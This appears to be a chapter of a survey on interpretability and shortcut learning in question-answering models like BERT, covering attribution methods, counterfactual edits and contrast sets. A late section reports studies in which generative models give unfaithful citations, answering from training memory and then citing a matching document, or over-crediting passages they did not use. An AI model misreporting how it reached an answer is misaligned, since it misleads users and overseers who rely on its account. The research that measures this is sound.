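| Also in the question | 22.9 | 12.0 | 17.9 | 6.0 |
| Close to the answer | 9.5 | 13.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |

Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the early layers connect the question with the passage, while the later layers focus on the answer and the words around it. In one example, the question is why the football club Polonia was relegated in 2013, and the answer is "disastrous financial situation". The important words in the first three layers include "Polonia", "relegated" and "because", as well as parts of the answer. This is encouraging, since "because" marks the financial situation as a reason for the relegation.

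The trend is uneven between the first and last layers. On SQuAD, the share of question words fell to 12.3% in the eighth layer, rose to 18.9% in the ninth and fell again to 10.2% in the tenth. In the first and last layers, at least 39% of the top five words belong to none of the three categories, and punctuation marks make up about 11%. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019), in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, also found high scores for separators and punctuation in BERT's early layers. They used a related attribution method, DeepLIFT, but presented only one question.

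BERT may still be using the question despite the fall in question words, because each layer mixes information from different words. By the last layer, the vector at "situation" may contain information from "because" or from the question itself. A high score there applies to the position and all the information the network has gathered at it. Only the scores for the first layer, before any mixing, come close to being scores for words.

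### Rival numbers in "how many" questions

Ramnath and colleagues looked separately at 799 SQuAD questions about quantities, such as "how many" or "how much". These questions are useful for studying the answer-type shortcut because a passage often contains several numbers. One question is how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos have made, and the answer is "eight". In BERT's later layers, "four" and "second" also had high scores, though neither is needed for the answer.

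For each layer, Ramnath and colleagues divided the number of numerical words among the top five words by the number in the whole passage. From the first layer to the last, this ratio rose from 5.6% to 15.5% on SQuAD and from 12.9% to 22.6% on DuoRC. Yet BERT answered 87.35% of these SQuAD questions exactly right. The researchers found this puzzling because they had expected a model to consider rival numbers early on and rule them out before the final layers.

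The rise could mean that BERT looks for anything of the right type and picks a number by some superficial cue. But there are other explanations. One is the way BERT chooses a span, since raising one word's score lowers the probability of its rivals. In the earlier example with invented numbers, "gravity" had a probability of 0.84 and "drizzle" was its strongest rival. A tiny increase in the score of "gravity" raises this probability at a rate of 0.13 per unit, and a tiny increase in the score of "drizzle" lowers it at a rate of 0.10. "Drizzle" therefore has about three-quarters as much influence on the probability as "gravity" itself, but in the opposite direction.

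Ramnath and colleagues measure a word's importance by the length of its vector, which is never negative, so the measure can't show whether the word supports or opposes the answer. A number that BERT correctly treats as a rival to the answer can rank as high as one that supports it. The length also breaks the completeness rule. If a word's vector has just two scores, 0.3 and −0.3, they add up to zero, but the length is 0.42, so a word with no net contribution can look important.

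The correct answer is usually a number too, so some of the increase in numbers may be the answer moving up the ranking. Ramnath and colleagues do not say that they excluded the answer from the count, and the share of answer words in the top five also rises from layer to layer.

The high accuracy is evidence that the model does more than pick any number at random, which would often fail in a passage with several. The model could still be using a shortcut that combines answer type with closeness to question words, the two cues that FastQA relied on. To test this, researchers would have to edit passages so that the number nearest the question words is the wrong answer. Attribution scores could help them choose which passages to edit.

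### Comparing a model's words with those people mark

*A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2021) compares the words most important to a model's answer with the words that competent readers marked as justifying the answer. It does this for BERT and three earlier networks, BiDAF, DCN and QANet, all trained on SQuAD.

They ranked the words of each passage by integrated gradients, again using the length of the vector of scores. They then removed words one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model gave a wrong answer. The removed words formed the model's rationale. They had to remove the fewest words for BERT, on average 7.2% of the passage, compared with 21.5% for DCN.

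For the human rationales, the researchers chose 500 questions, divided equally among "what", "where", "which", "who", "when", "why" and "how". Two annotators marked the passage words they considered most important for reaching the answer, and were told not to mark only the answer. The annotators then resolved their differences, and the researchers dropped the questions on which the two could not agree.

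Precision is the share of words in the model's rationale that people also marked, and recall is the share of words people marked that are also in the model's rationale. In one passage, Marie Curie is the first female recipient of the Nobel Prize, and the question is what she was the first female recipient of. The human rationale has seven words, not counting "of": "Maria", "Curie", "first", "female", "recipient", "Nobel" and "Prize". BERT's has only "Nobel" and "Prize", so its precision is 100% and its recall is 2/7, or 29%. Those two words are also the answer, so BERT's rationale is empty if the answer is excluded.

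The paper's abstract puts precision at about 40–80% and recall at 6–19%. Its detailed results, shown here in percent, do not match those ranges.

| Model | Precision, with answer | Recall, with answer | Precision, without answer | Recall, without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 5.1 |
| BiDAF | 85.8 | 19.8 | 29.4 | 8.7 |
| DCN | 65.1 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 14.4 |
| QANet | 83.1 | 19.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 |

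Ramnath and colleagues also write that precision drops by roughly 10–20% without the answer, but the table shows drops of 42 to 72 percentage points, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The text and the table both show that the models' rationales miss most of what people marked. The table also shows that much of the apparent agreement comes from the answer itself.

Low recall could mean that the models find answers without most of the proper evidence, or it could result from how the procedure extracts a rationale. In the toy case, if people mark both words as evidence, a model that needs both words gets lower recall than one that needs only either word. When the model needs both, removing one is enough to change its answer, so its rationale has one word and its recall is 50%. When either word suffices, both must be removed before the answer changes, so the rationale has both words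 and recall is 100%.

Removing an answer word is also especially likely to cause an error, because the model can no longer see the full answer. Answer words often rank near the top, so the procedure may stop before it reaches the words the model used to find the answer. In the Curie example, BERT's short rationale does not show whether it used "female" or "recipient". BERT has the lowest recall of the four models but is the most accurate on SQuAD, and Ramnath and colleagues conclude that existing attribution methods do not yield meaningful rationales for it.

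Human rationales are also an imperfect standard. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) examined them on six datasets, including one for reading comprehension. They tested whether a model made the same prediction when given only the words people had marked, and how much its confidence fell without them. Even for RoBERTa, their most accurate model, removing the marked words lowered the probability of its prediction by only about 0.3 to 0.5 on average.

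In one of their examples, the task was to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotators marked evidence for the date but left out the album's title, probably because they found it obvious which album the passage was about. Given only the marked words, the model lost nearly all its confidence. In other cases, annotators marked one piece of evidence and missed a second that supported the answer equally well. A model that used the second piece would get no credit for it.

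Carton and colleagues also removed words from the text, so unfamiliar input may account for some of these results. But their examples show that people often mark less than a model needs, or only some of the evidence it could properly use. Comparing a model's rationale with a human one is more useful for finding irrelevant words than for proving that the model missed evidence. In the Curie passage, for instance, DCN's rationale included "most", "famous", "people" and "born", which have nothing to do with the prize.

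### Hidden states as a second view of the layers

Researchers can also study the vectors inside BERT, known as hidden states, without attribution. Before Ramnath and colleagues' work, van Aken, Winter and colleagues reduced each word's vector to two dimensions and plotted the words layer by layer in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019). Words with similar vectors appear close together in these plots.

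In the early layers, words formed groups by topic. For a SQuAD question asking for a common punishment in the UK and Ireland, words about schools formed one group and names of countries formed another. In the middle layers, "detention" moved near the words for the schools and countries that use it. Later, the question words moved close to the words of the sentence containing the answer, and in the last layers "detention" separated from all the other words.

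To check these impressions, van Aken and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover particular information from the vectors at each layer. One probe classified sentences as relevant or irrelevant to the question, and its accuracy rose in the higher layers. Another predicted the type of question, and from the fifth layer onward it did better on a BERT trained on SQuAD than on one without that training. This fits the importance of answer type in SQuAD but is not in itself a sign of a shortcut.

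A model that only matched words could produce much the same plots, even though they resemble an orderly process of reading. In SQuAD, van Aken and colleagues counted the sentence containing the answer as the relevant one, and that sentence usually resembles the question. The question words may therefore move toward it because of its meaning or because it shares words with the question. In one failure, the question words had grouped with the wrong sentence, and the model took its answer, "lectures", from that sentence.

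Albilali, Al-Twairesh and Hosny (2021), in *What does BERT learn from Arabic machine reading comprehension datasets?*, combined such plots with distractors. They tested AraBERT, an Arabic model with BERT-base's design, by shuffling the words of the question together with those of a random sentence from the passage and adding the result. On the Arabic questions of TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset, AraBERT's F1 fell from 81.70 to 62.90.

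In one example, AraBERT was asked when the footballer Kevin De Bruyne joined Manchester City. It correctly answered "2015" from the original passage, but when shuffled text was added as a distractor, it chose "2012" from that text. At layer 7, the question words were close to the distractor and far from the relevant sentence. Albilali and colleagues interpret this as the model failing because it had not found the right evidence by that layer. But the question words were also far from the relevant sentence in the original passage, so in this example the model did not need them to be close to answer correctly.

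Probes have a related limitation, since a classifier may recover the question type from a layer even if later layers don't use that information. Albilali and colleagues describe a method by Elazar and colleagues (2020) that addresses this by removing one kind of information from the network and measuring how much its predictions change.

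## Testing explanations by changing the facts in the text

An attribution can look sensible and still be wrong about which words the model relied on. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks right to people, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Comparing the words an attribution highlights with the words people mark measures only plausibility.

A counterfactual edit is a readable change to the question or passage, made to see whether the model's answer changes as it should. This provides an independent check on faithfulness. If the scores suggest that the model relied on a certain fact, changing that fact should change the answer.

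### Two documentaries

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) discusses a HotpotQA question that asks whether two films are both documentaries. The passage calls each film a documentary, and a RoBERTa model correctly answers "yes". Integrated gradients and DiffMask, a method that learns which words it can hide without changing the model's answer, both give high scores to the two occurrences of "documentary". These scores make it look as if the model checked what kind of film each one was.

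Ye and colleagues then replaced "documentary" with "romance" for the first film only, for the second only, and for both. They call the original passage and its three altered versions a neighbourhood. The correct answer is "yes" only for the original, but the model answered "yes" for all four, so it cannot have been comparing the two films in the way the scores suggested.

A third attribution method, which scores pairs of words, had given "documentary" little weight and attributed the answer mainly to links with the question. Its scores looked less convincing to a human reader but matched the model's behaviour better.

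Ye and colleagues concede that the edits are not perfectly natural, since a romance film about smoking is unlikely. But they argue that masking part of a question often makes it nonsensical, so it is unclear what the model should do.

### Predicting behaviour from the scores

To compare attribution methods, Ye and colleagues turned this example into a general procedure:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as "it compares the two films' types".
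2. Edit the text and run the model on every version. For the films, the hypothesis counts as true if the answer changes at least once, and false if it never does.
3. Go back to the scores for the original text alone and use them to predict the result of step 2.

For the last step, they add up the scores of the words that matter to the hypothesis. If P is the set of these words and sᵢ is the score of word *i*, the total is

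f = Σ sᵢ, for all *i* in P

For a method that scores pairs of words, f is the sum of the scores of all pairs with at least one word in P. If f is above a certain threshold, we predict that the answer will change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two occurrences of "documentary" score 0.15 and 0.10 and the threshold is 0.20. Then f is 0.25, and we would wrongly predict that the answer about the two films will change.

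They applied the procedure to three kinds of question. The first set contains 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, each with four versions.

The second set contains 50 HotpotQA questions that link two facts. One question describes a woman and asks what government position she held. The attribution scores connected "what government position" with "United States Ambassador" in the passage, which suggested that the model was ignoring the description. Ye and colleagues added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and the model's answer changed to "United States secretary". For each question, two of the researchers each wrote one such sentence. They used the main clause's share of the question's total attribution score to predict whether either sentence would change the model's answer.

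The third set contains 276 SQuAD questions with Jia and Liang's AddSent distractors. For this set, f is the total score of the names and numbers in the question, since a model that uses all of them should be harder to mislead. In the second and third sets, unlike the first, the correct answer stays the same, so a good model should keep it.

They tested seven attribution methods. LIME and SHAP hide various combinations of words, fit a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, and use each word's weight in that model as its score. Archipelago scores a pair of words by masking nearly everything else.

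The remaining two methods use attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that control how much each word's vector takes from every other word's. Attention attribution applies integrated gradients to these weights instead of to the words. Ye and colleagues considered this flawed because it changes the weights in all layers at once, although the weights in higher layers depend on those in lower layers. Their version, layer-wise attention attribution, changes one layer at a time and lets the network compute the others normally. It is the pairwise method used in the example of the two films.

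The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no questions | Questions linking two facts | SQuAD with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| The model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
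| Archipelago | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Layer-wise attention attribution did best in all three, but its lead is clear only on the yes/no questions, where it got 42 of 50 right and the best single-word methods got 36. On the questions linking two facts, it beat SHAP by one question. Ye and colleagues suggest that scoring pairs of words works better because answering a question involves matching words in the question with words in the passage, and separate scores for each word cannot show those matches.

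All the accuracy percentages are somewhat too high, because the researchers set each method's threshold to whatever gave the best accuracy on the same questions. They also report the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold and is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. On the yes/no questions, the model's confidence had an AUC of 49.8%, no better than guessing, yet it reached 64.0% accuracy with the best threshold. Integrated gradients had an AUC of 75.2% and the layer-wise method 87.9%, so both did better than guessing.

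The first row of the table is also evidence about the model itself. The more common outcome accounts for 52% of the yes/no questions, so the model gave the same answer to all four versions of about half the questions, even though the correct answer differed between versions. The model scored 77.2 F1 on HotpotQA, comparable to other strong models of the time.

Some influences don't appear in word scores. When Ye and colleagues changed only the order of the paragraphs, the model often gave a different answer. They suspect it had learned to favour certain positions in the text, a preference that no current attribution method could reveal.

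### Editing who did what, and which came first

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* starts from the proper route to an answer. Besides setting out criteria for right evidence, Ray Choudhury and colleagues wrote down the steps a careful reader would take for two kinds of question. One of their comparison questions asks which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*:

1. Interpret the question. The answer is the film with the smaller release date.
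2. Find the two films in the passage, with their dates, 2003 and 1932.
3. Compare the dates. Since 1932 is smaller, the answer is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.

The other kind of question requires coreference resolution, or working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. If a passage says that Barack Obama was president and that "he" was born in Hawaii, a reader has to connect "he" with Obama to say who was born there.

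Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested only the last step, which depends on the first. The second step is mostly trivial in their data because names are usually written the same way in the question and the passage.

For comparison questions, the researchers replaced the comparison word with its opposite. For example, changing "earlier" to "later" in a question comparing two films made the other film the correct answer. The questions came from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the researchers gave the models only the two or three sentences needed to answer each one.

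For coreference, they edited 100 passages by hand from Quoref, a dataset whose questions require readers to connect pronouns with names. In one passage, the composer Górecki says he had an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person with that aunt. In the edited version, he says, "I had a nephew named Mike Wazowski. He had an aunt in Auschwitz." The answer is now "Wazowski". Górecki's name is still in the passage, so a model that picks the most frequently mentioned person will get one of the two versions wrong.

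They trained five models. The table gives F1, and its last column is for comparison words that did not occur in the training data.

| Model | Coreference, original | Coreference, edited | Comparison, original | Comparison, edited | Comparison, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
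| BERT-medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

On comparison questions, four of the models did nearly as well after the edit as before. A model that did not use the comparison word would give the same film as its answer both times and be right exactly once, so its two scores would add up to about 100. BERT-medium's scores add up to 193.9, so it clearly used the word. BERT-small's add up to only 113.5.

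The coreference edits lowered every model's performance, BERT-base's the most. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models do not follow the expected steps for these questions. But the researchers do not report how well people did on the edited passages, so some of the drop could be because those passages are harder.

Passing the test would not have proved that a model resolves pronouns either. In the new sentences about the nephew, "Mike Wazowski" is right next to "an aunt in Auschwitz", so a model could pick the name because it is near words from the question, which is one of the oldest known shortcuts.

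### Comparison words the models had not seen

The models did well on edited comparison questions, but they may have learned how to handle six particular words rather than how to compare. The training data contained both "younger" and "older", for instance. To test this, Ray Choudhury and colleagues replaced the comparison words with opposites absent from the training data, such as "more junior" or "longer ago". RoBERTa-large's score fell from 98.9 to 77.2 and BERT-base's from 91.8 to 58.1. Most of these questions name two candidates, so guessing would be right about half the time. Scores were similar when the models had full paragraphs to read, with RoBERTa-large at 96.4 on the familiar words and 74.8 on the new ones.

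Ray Choudhury and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models had memorised lexical patterns. That is probably true to some extent, but the size of the drop is doubtful because some of the replacements are flawed. Their appendix lists "less recently" as an opposite of both "first" and "earlier". A film that came out less recently than another came out earlier, so the correct answer would stay the same, and a model that understood the new wording would be marked wrong. The appendix also lists "thereafter" as an opposite of "earlier", which doesn't fit naturally into a question about two films. The scores are not broken down by replacement, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop these replacements caused.

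### Could a simple rule explain the scores?

The models did not seem to follow the expected steps for coreference, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested whether a simple rule would produce the same results. The rule picks the passage sentence closest to the question, then returns a named entity of the right type from that sentence, such as a person for most "who" questions. A BERT classifier predicted the type from the question with 85.7% accuracy.

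Of the four ways tried for picking the sentence, counting shared words worked best, with 21.5 F1 on the coreference questions and 26.68 on SQuAD. Comparing sentence vectors from a neural network gave 20.43 and 25.91, and using the longest common sequence of words gave 17.2 and 19.59. Always taking the first sentence gave 12.3 and 21.62.

Even BERT-small scored 50.94 F1 on the full set of coreference questions, more than twice as high as the best version of the rule. The models therefore cannot be answering every question using only this rule.

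This does not rule out shortcuts in general. A model may still follow the rule on questions where it works, or combine it with other rules. FastQA's results also suggest that a network can learn a much better version of a cue than researchers can write by hand. The fixed rule's maximum possible score on SQuAD is also low because it returns only named entities, so it can never give an answer such as "property damage".

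### Contrast sets

Other researchers had already collected edits like these on a larger scale. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose that a dataset's creators slightly edit some of its test questions, typically in ways that change the correct answer. Each original question and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set if it answers all of them correctly.

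The reason for the small changes is that they leave most cues in place. If a model picks an answer because of some pattern in the original, the pattern will usually survive the edit and now lead to a wrong answer. AddSent does almost the opposite, since it changes the passage but leaves the correct answer as it was. (Ray Choudhury and colleagues distinguish their own edits from contrast sets on the ground that theirs change the answer, but most of Gardner and colleagues' edits do too.)

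Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets without using a model, because they did not want to target one model's faults. Most edits took one to three minutes. For Quoref, they turned questions about a person into questions about that person's nationality or father, inserted sentences between a pronoun and the name it refers to, and replaced names with rarer ones. For ROPES, a dataset in which readers apply a background text about causes to a new situation, they reversed a cause in the background, so that a hormone stopped plants from growing instead of making them grow.

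The table gives results for four of the reading-comprehension datasets. The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and accuracy for BoolQ, which has yes/no questions.

| Dataset | Model | Original questions | Edited questions | Consistent sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN (based on BERT-large) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
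| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

Some members of Gardner's team also answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions, leaving out those they had written themselves. They scored 95.2 on the Quoref originals and 88.4 on the edits, and 76.0 and 73.0 on ROPES. The edits were slightly harder for people, but XLNet's score on Quoref fell more than twice as much as theirs. This makes it less likely that greater difficulty alone explains RoBERTa-large's 21-point drop on Ray Choudhury and colleagues' edits of Quoref, although the two groups edited the passages differently.

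Consistency is always lower than the score on either version, because it requires several correct answers. Each set in ROPES contains one original and one edited question. If RoBERTa's results on the two questions were independent, it would have answered both correctly in about 15.5% of sets (0.477 × 0.325). It did so in 17.6%, so a correct answer to the original was hardly any evidence that the model could handle a small change to it.

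In DROP, one likely shortcut is relying on the order in which the passage mentions events. Many DROP questions ask which of two events happened first, and questions about the order of events typically follow the order of the paragraph. MTMSN's score fell to 47.3 F1 on edits that changed the order of events in the question, the passage or the dates. It scored 67.5 F1 on edits that added a reasoning step, although these should be harder for a model that reads properly.

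Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failure shows that a model's behaviour differs from what the task requires, but success shows only that the model handled those particular edits.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) presents a related benchmark that gives each question two passages, one sufficient for answering it and one not. For questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, it creates the insufficient passage by replacing one key fact with an irrelevant one.

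### When occlusion and integrated gradients disagree

Ray Choudhury and colleagues combined their edits with attribution to see whether the two kinds of evidence agree. For each question, they compared the average attribution score of words that should matter with that of words that should not. In comparison questions, the words that should matter are the ones expressing the comparison, such as "more recently". The words that should not matter are the rest of the question, except for verbs and the things being compared. In coreference questions, the words that should matter are the passage words that refer to the relevant person, such as "Barack Obama" and "he".

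The two kinds of evidence align on a question if the model answers both the original and the edited version exactly right and the words that should matter score significantly higher than the other words. The alignment score is the percentage of questions where they align. As a check, Ray Choudhury and colleagues divided the words at random and found significant differences on only 5% to 8% of questions.

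| Model | Comparison, integrated gradients | Comparison, occlusion | Coreference, integrated gradients | Coreference, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

Larger models generally rely more on the right words according to occlusion, but less according to integrated gradients. By the second method, BERT-small relies on them most, although it could barely answer the comparison questions.

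Ray Choudhury and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that integrated gradients does not reliably capture what the models do. If so, occlusion would be the better method, because its trend fits the edit results, in which larger models mostly did better.

The second explanation is that integrated gradients is faithful, but relying heavily on these words is harmful. BERT-small got 87% of the original questions right when they contained "earlier", "first" or "older", but 28% of the others. Those three words are 2.1 times as frequent in the training data as all the other comparison words together. The model may have learned to react strongly to a few common words without learning to compare. If so, a high attribution score for the "right" words would not be a sign of good reading, which would undermine using attribution to test for it. Ray Choudhury and colleagues do not decide between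 the two explanations.

The alignment score is defined as a percentage of all questions, but BERT-small cannot have answered more than 45.3% of the edited comparison questions exactly right, which would make a score of 86.3% impossible. The published scores must therefore cover only the questions that a model got right both before and after the edit. Swapping the comparison word changed the model's answer to each of these questions, showing that the word influenced it. A faithful method should therefore have picked out the comparison word for most of these questions in every model. Occlusion usually missed it in BERT-small, and integrated gradients usually missed it in the two largest models.

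Occlusion may have missed the importance of words such as "earlier" in BERT-small because masking a word is not the same as replacing it. The figures of 87% and 28% would be expected if BERT-small usually chose the older person or earlier film regardless of the question. Masking "earlier" would then leave the answer unchanged, so the word would get a low score, but replacing it with "later" might change the answer. This resembles the toy case in which either of two words was enough, except that here the model's default choice takes the place of the second word.

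The scores also have technical weaknesses. A question usually has only one or two comparison words, which makes a significance test unreliable. For integrated gradients, Ray Choudhury and colleagues used the length of each word's vector of scores, which has the same drawbacks as in Ramnath and colleagues' work. The coreference results are based on very few questions. BERT-small's 83.3% and 33.3% correspond to 5 and 2 out of 6 questions, or to the same fractions of a small multiple of 6.

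### Does either method win elsewhere?

Studies of other models have not settled whether occlusion or integrated gradients is more faithful. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) took texts that BERT had to classify and removed the words each method scored highest. When it removed only a few words, those chosen by occlusion affected the model more. As it removed more, integrated gradients gradually overtook occlusion on one of the two measures. The better method therefore depends partly on how many words the researcher wants to identify.

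*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) masked the supposedly important words and retrained the model so that it would be familiar with masked text. If the words were important, the retrained model should do much worse. For one pre-BERT network, integrated gradients was the worst method on film reviews but among the best on the bAbI stories. In general, it was not necessarily more faithful than the plain gradient.

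*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested whether attribution methods can find known shortcuts in text classifiers. With BERT, the choice of baseline also affected the results of integrated gradients, but the number of points on the path did not. Ray Choudhury and colleagues used the mask token as the baseline, while Ramnath and colleagues used a vector of zeros, so their results are not directly comparable even though they used the same method.

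When occlusion masks a word, a model's output may change because the mask is unfamiliar input rather than because the word is missing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) argues that this can make an otherwise sound method unfaithful, and proposes training models to handle masked input. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) instead uses a program to rewrite the text fluently. It found that the same attribution method can perform very differently on a model trained for one dataset than on a general instruction-following model.

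### Newer tests on generative models

Researchers now apply the same kind of test to models that write their answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested three such models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 1,204 pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, where both questions in a pair are about the same passage. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, predicted the tested model's answer to the second question given its answer to the first, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

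When the explanation quoted the passage sentence with the highest attribution score, the predictions' exact-match accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points. When it listed the highest-scoring words instead, accuracy hardly changed and fell slightly for two of the three models. These results fit Ye and colleagues' suspicion that scores for single words poorly describe how a model answers from a passage.

But an explanation can improve predictions of a model's answers without showing how that model reached them. The largest gains, 18 to 24 points, came from the step-by-step reasoning that the tested models wrote before answering. Hong and Roth then gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama-3's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama-3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. Most of the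 gain therefore came from information about the passage that would help with any model. The sentence scores may have helped in the same way. In a second test, which trained a smaller model to imitate the answers, the benefits of attribution-based explanations did not follow the same pattern.

Some evaluations still measure plausibility. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proposes an attribution method for generative models and evaluates it partly against words that GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as necessary for the answer. On the question about the two films, such a check would favour the methods that highlighted "documentary", even though changing that word had no effect.

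A generative model can also cite its sources, and those citations can be unfaithful too. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the document to produce the claim. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful. The model had apparently answered from information learned in training and then found a document that matched.

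The rate varies a lot with the model and the test. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured a rate of roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than the model it was trained from.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether models correctly report that a passage influenced their answers by asking the same question with and without the passage. A model not trained on these checks credited the passage in 98% of cases where it had influenced the answer and 65% of cases where it had not. After training on examples of the checks, models credited it in 86% to 92% of cases where it had influenced the answer and 21% to 38% of cases where it had not.

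## Why training teaches shortcuts

BERT's training signal contains only the start and end of the correct answer, not the reason for it. Training adjusts the network to lower a number called the loss, which for one example is

loss = −log P(correct start) − log P(correct end)

A model that only looks for a date in the Scholastic passage has the same loss as one that reads the passage properly if both give the correct span the same probability.

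Proper reading gives a lower loss than the shortcut only on anti-shortcut examples, such as a passage with two dates, so its benefit in training depends on how common these are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that reads properly always gives the correct start a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. A model that looks for a date does equally well when there is only one, but when there are two, it gives each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Switching to proper reading then lowers the average loss by 0.34 if half the training examples have two dates, but by only 0.03 if 5% do.

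The model also learns little more from an example once a shortcut solves it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct word's score is P − 1, where P is the probability the model gives that word. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01, so the example hardly changes the network. Training then does little to make the model use the evidence in the passage, even if that evidence fully justifies the answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical analysis by Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) that describes the same effect, in which lowering this kind of loss captures some useful features of the data and leaves others unlearned.

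Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Which Features Matter* that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to adopt some rules rather than others when the data allow both. Researchers try to measure that tendency in experiments on shortcuts, usually by controlling how often the shortcut works.

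### Two versions of every question

SQuAD has no labels for which questions have a shortcut, so Lai and colleagues built two datasets from it in which every question has a shortcut version and a challenging version. The challenging version requires the model to recognise a paraphrase. They produced the paraphrases by machine-translating text from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English.

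The dataset for the answer-type shortcut, QWM-Para, uses questions that start with "who", "when" or "where". Lai and colleagues paraphrased each question and discarded it if it still shared more than 25% of its content words with the answer sentence. In one example, the passage names both Beyoncé and Lisa, and a reader has to recognise that "the most influential music girl" and "the most powerful female musician" refer to the same person. For the shortcut version, they deleted the sentence about Lisa, leaving Beyoncé as the only person named.

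SpM-Para, the dataset for word overlap, starts from questions that share at least 75% of their content words with the answer sentence. The researchers paraphrased the answer sentence instead of the question. The challenging passage contains only the paraphrase, and the shortcut passage also contains the original sentence.

QWM-Para has 7,072 pairs and SpM-Para has 8,514. Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found 76 answerable. Of the 36 answerable challenging questions, 30 required the paraphrase, and 36 of the 40 shortcut questions could be solved with the intended shortcut, so the labels are mostly right.

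They then trained BiDAF and BERT-base on ten mixtures, with the share of shortcut questions ranging from 0% to 90%. BiDAF's F1 on the challenging questions of QWM-Para fell from 69 at 0% to 55 at 90%, while its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. BERT scored higher overall, but its results on challenging questions also dropped substantially. Both models showed the same pattern on SpM-Para.

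One test question asks when Luther graduated. According to the passage, he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. After training on challenging questions alone, BiDAF connected "graduate" with the master's degree. When more than 70% of its training questions had a shortcut, it looked only for something that fits "when", and the passage has two such dates.

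The total number of training questions stayed the same, so a QWM-Para mixture with 90% shortcut questions has only about 630 challenging ones. Lack of practice alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the shortcut versions contain the paraphrase too. In QWM-Para, the question has the same new wording in both versions, and in SpM-Para, the reworded sentence is still in the passage. A model could have learned paraphrasing from those examples, but it evidently learned less from them than from examples in which the shortcut failed.

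### Easier to fit, and learned first

Lai and colleagues suspected that shortcuts are easier to learn, and tested this in two ways. In one, they trained BERT on 1,000 questions, either all in the shortcut version or all in the challenging version, and counted the training steps it needed to answer those same questions. On the QWM-Para dataset, BERT reached an F1 score of 90 after 250 steps on the shortcut version and 350 on the challenging one.

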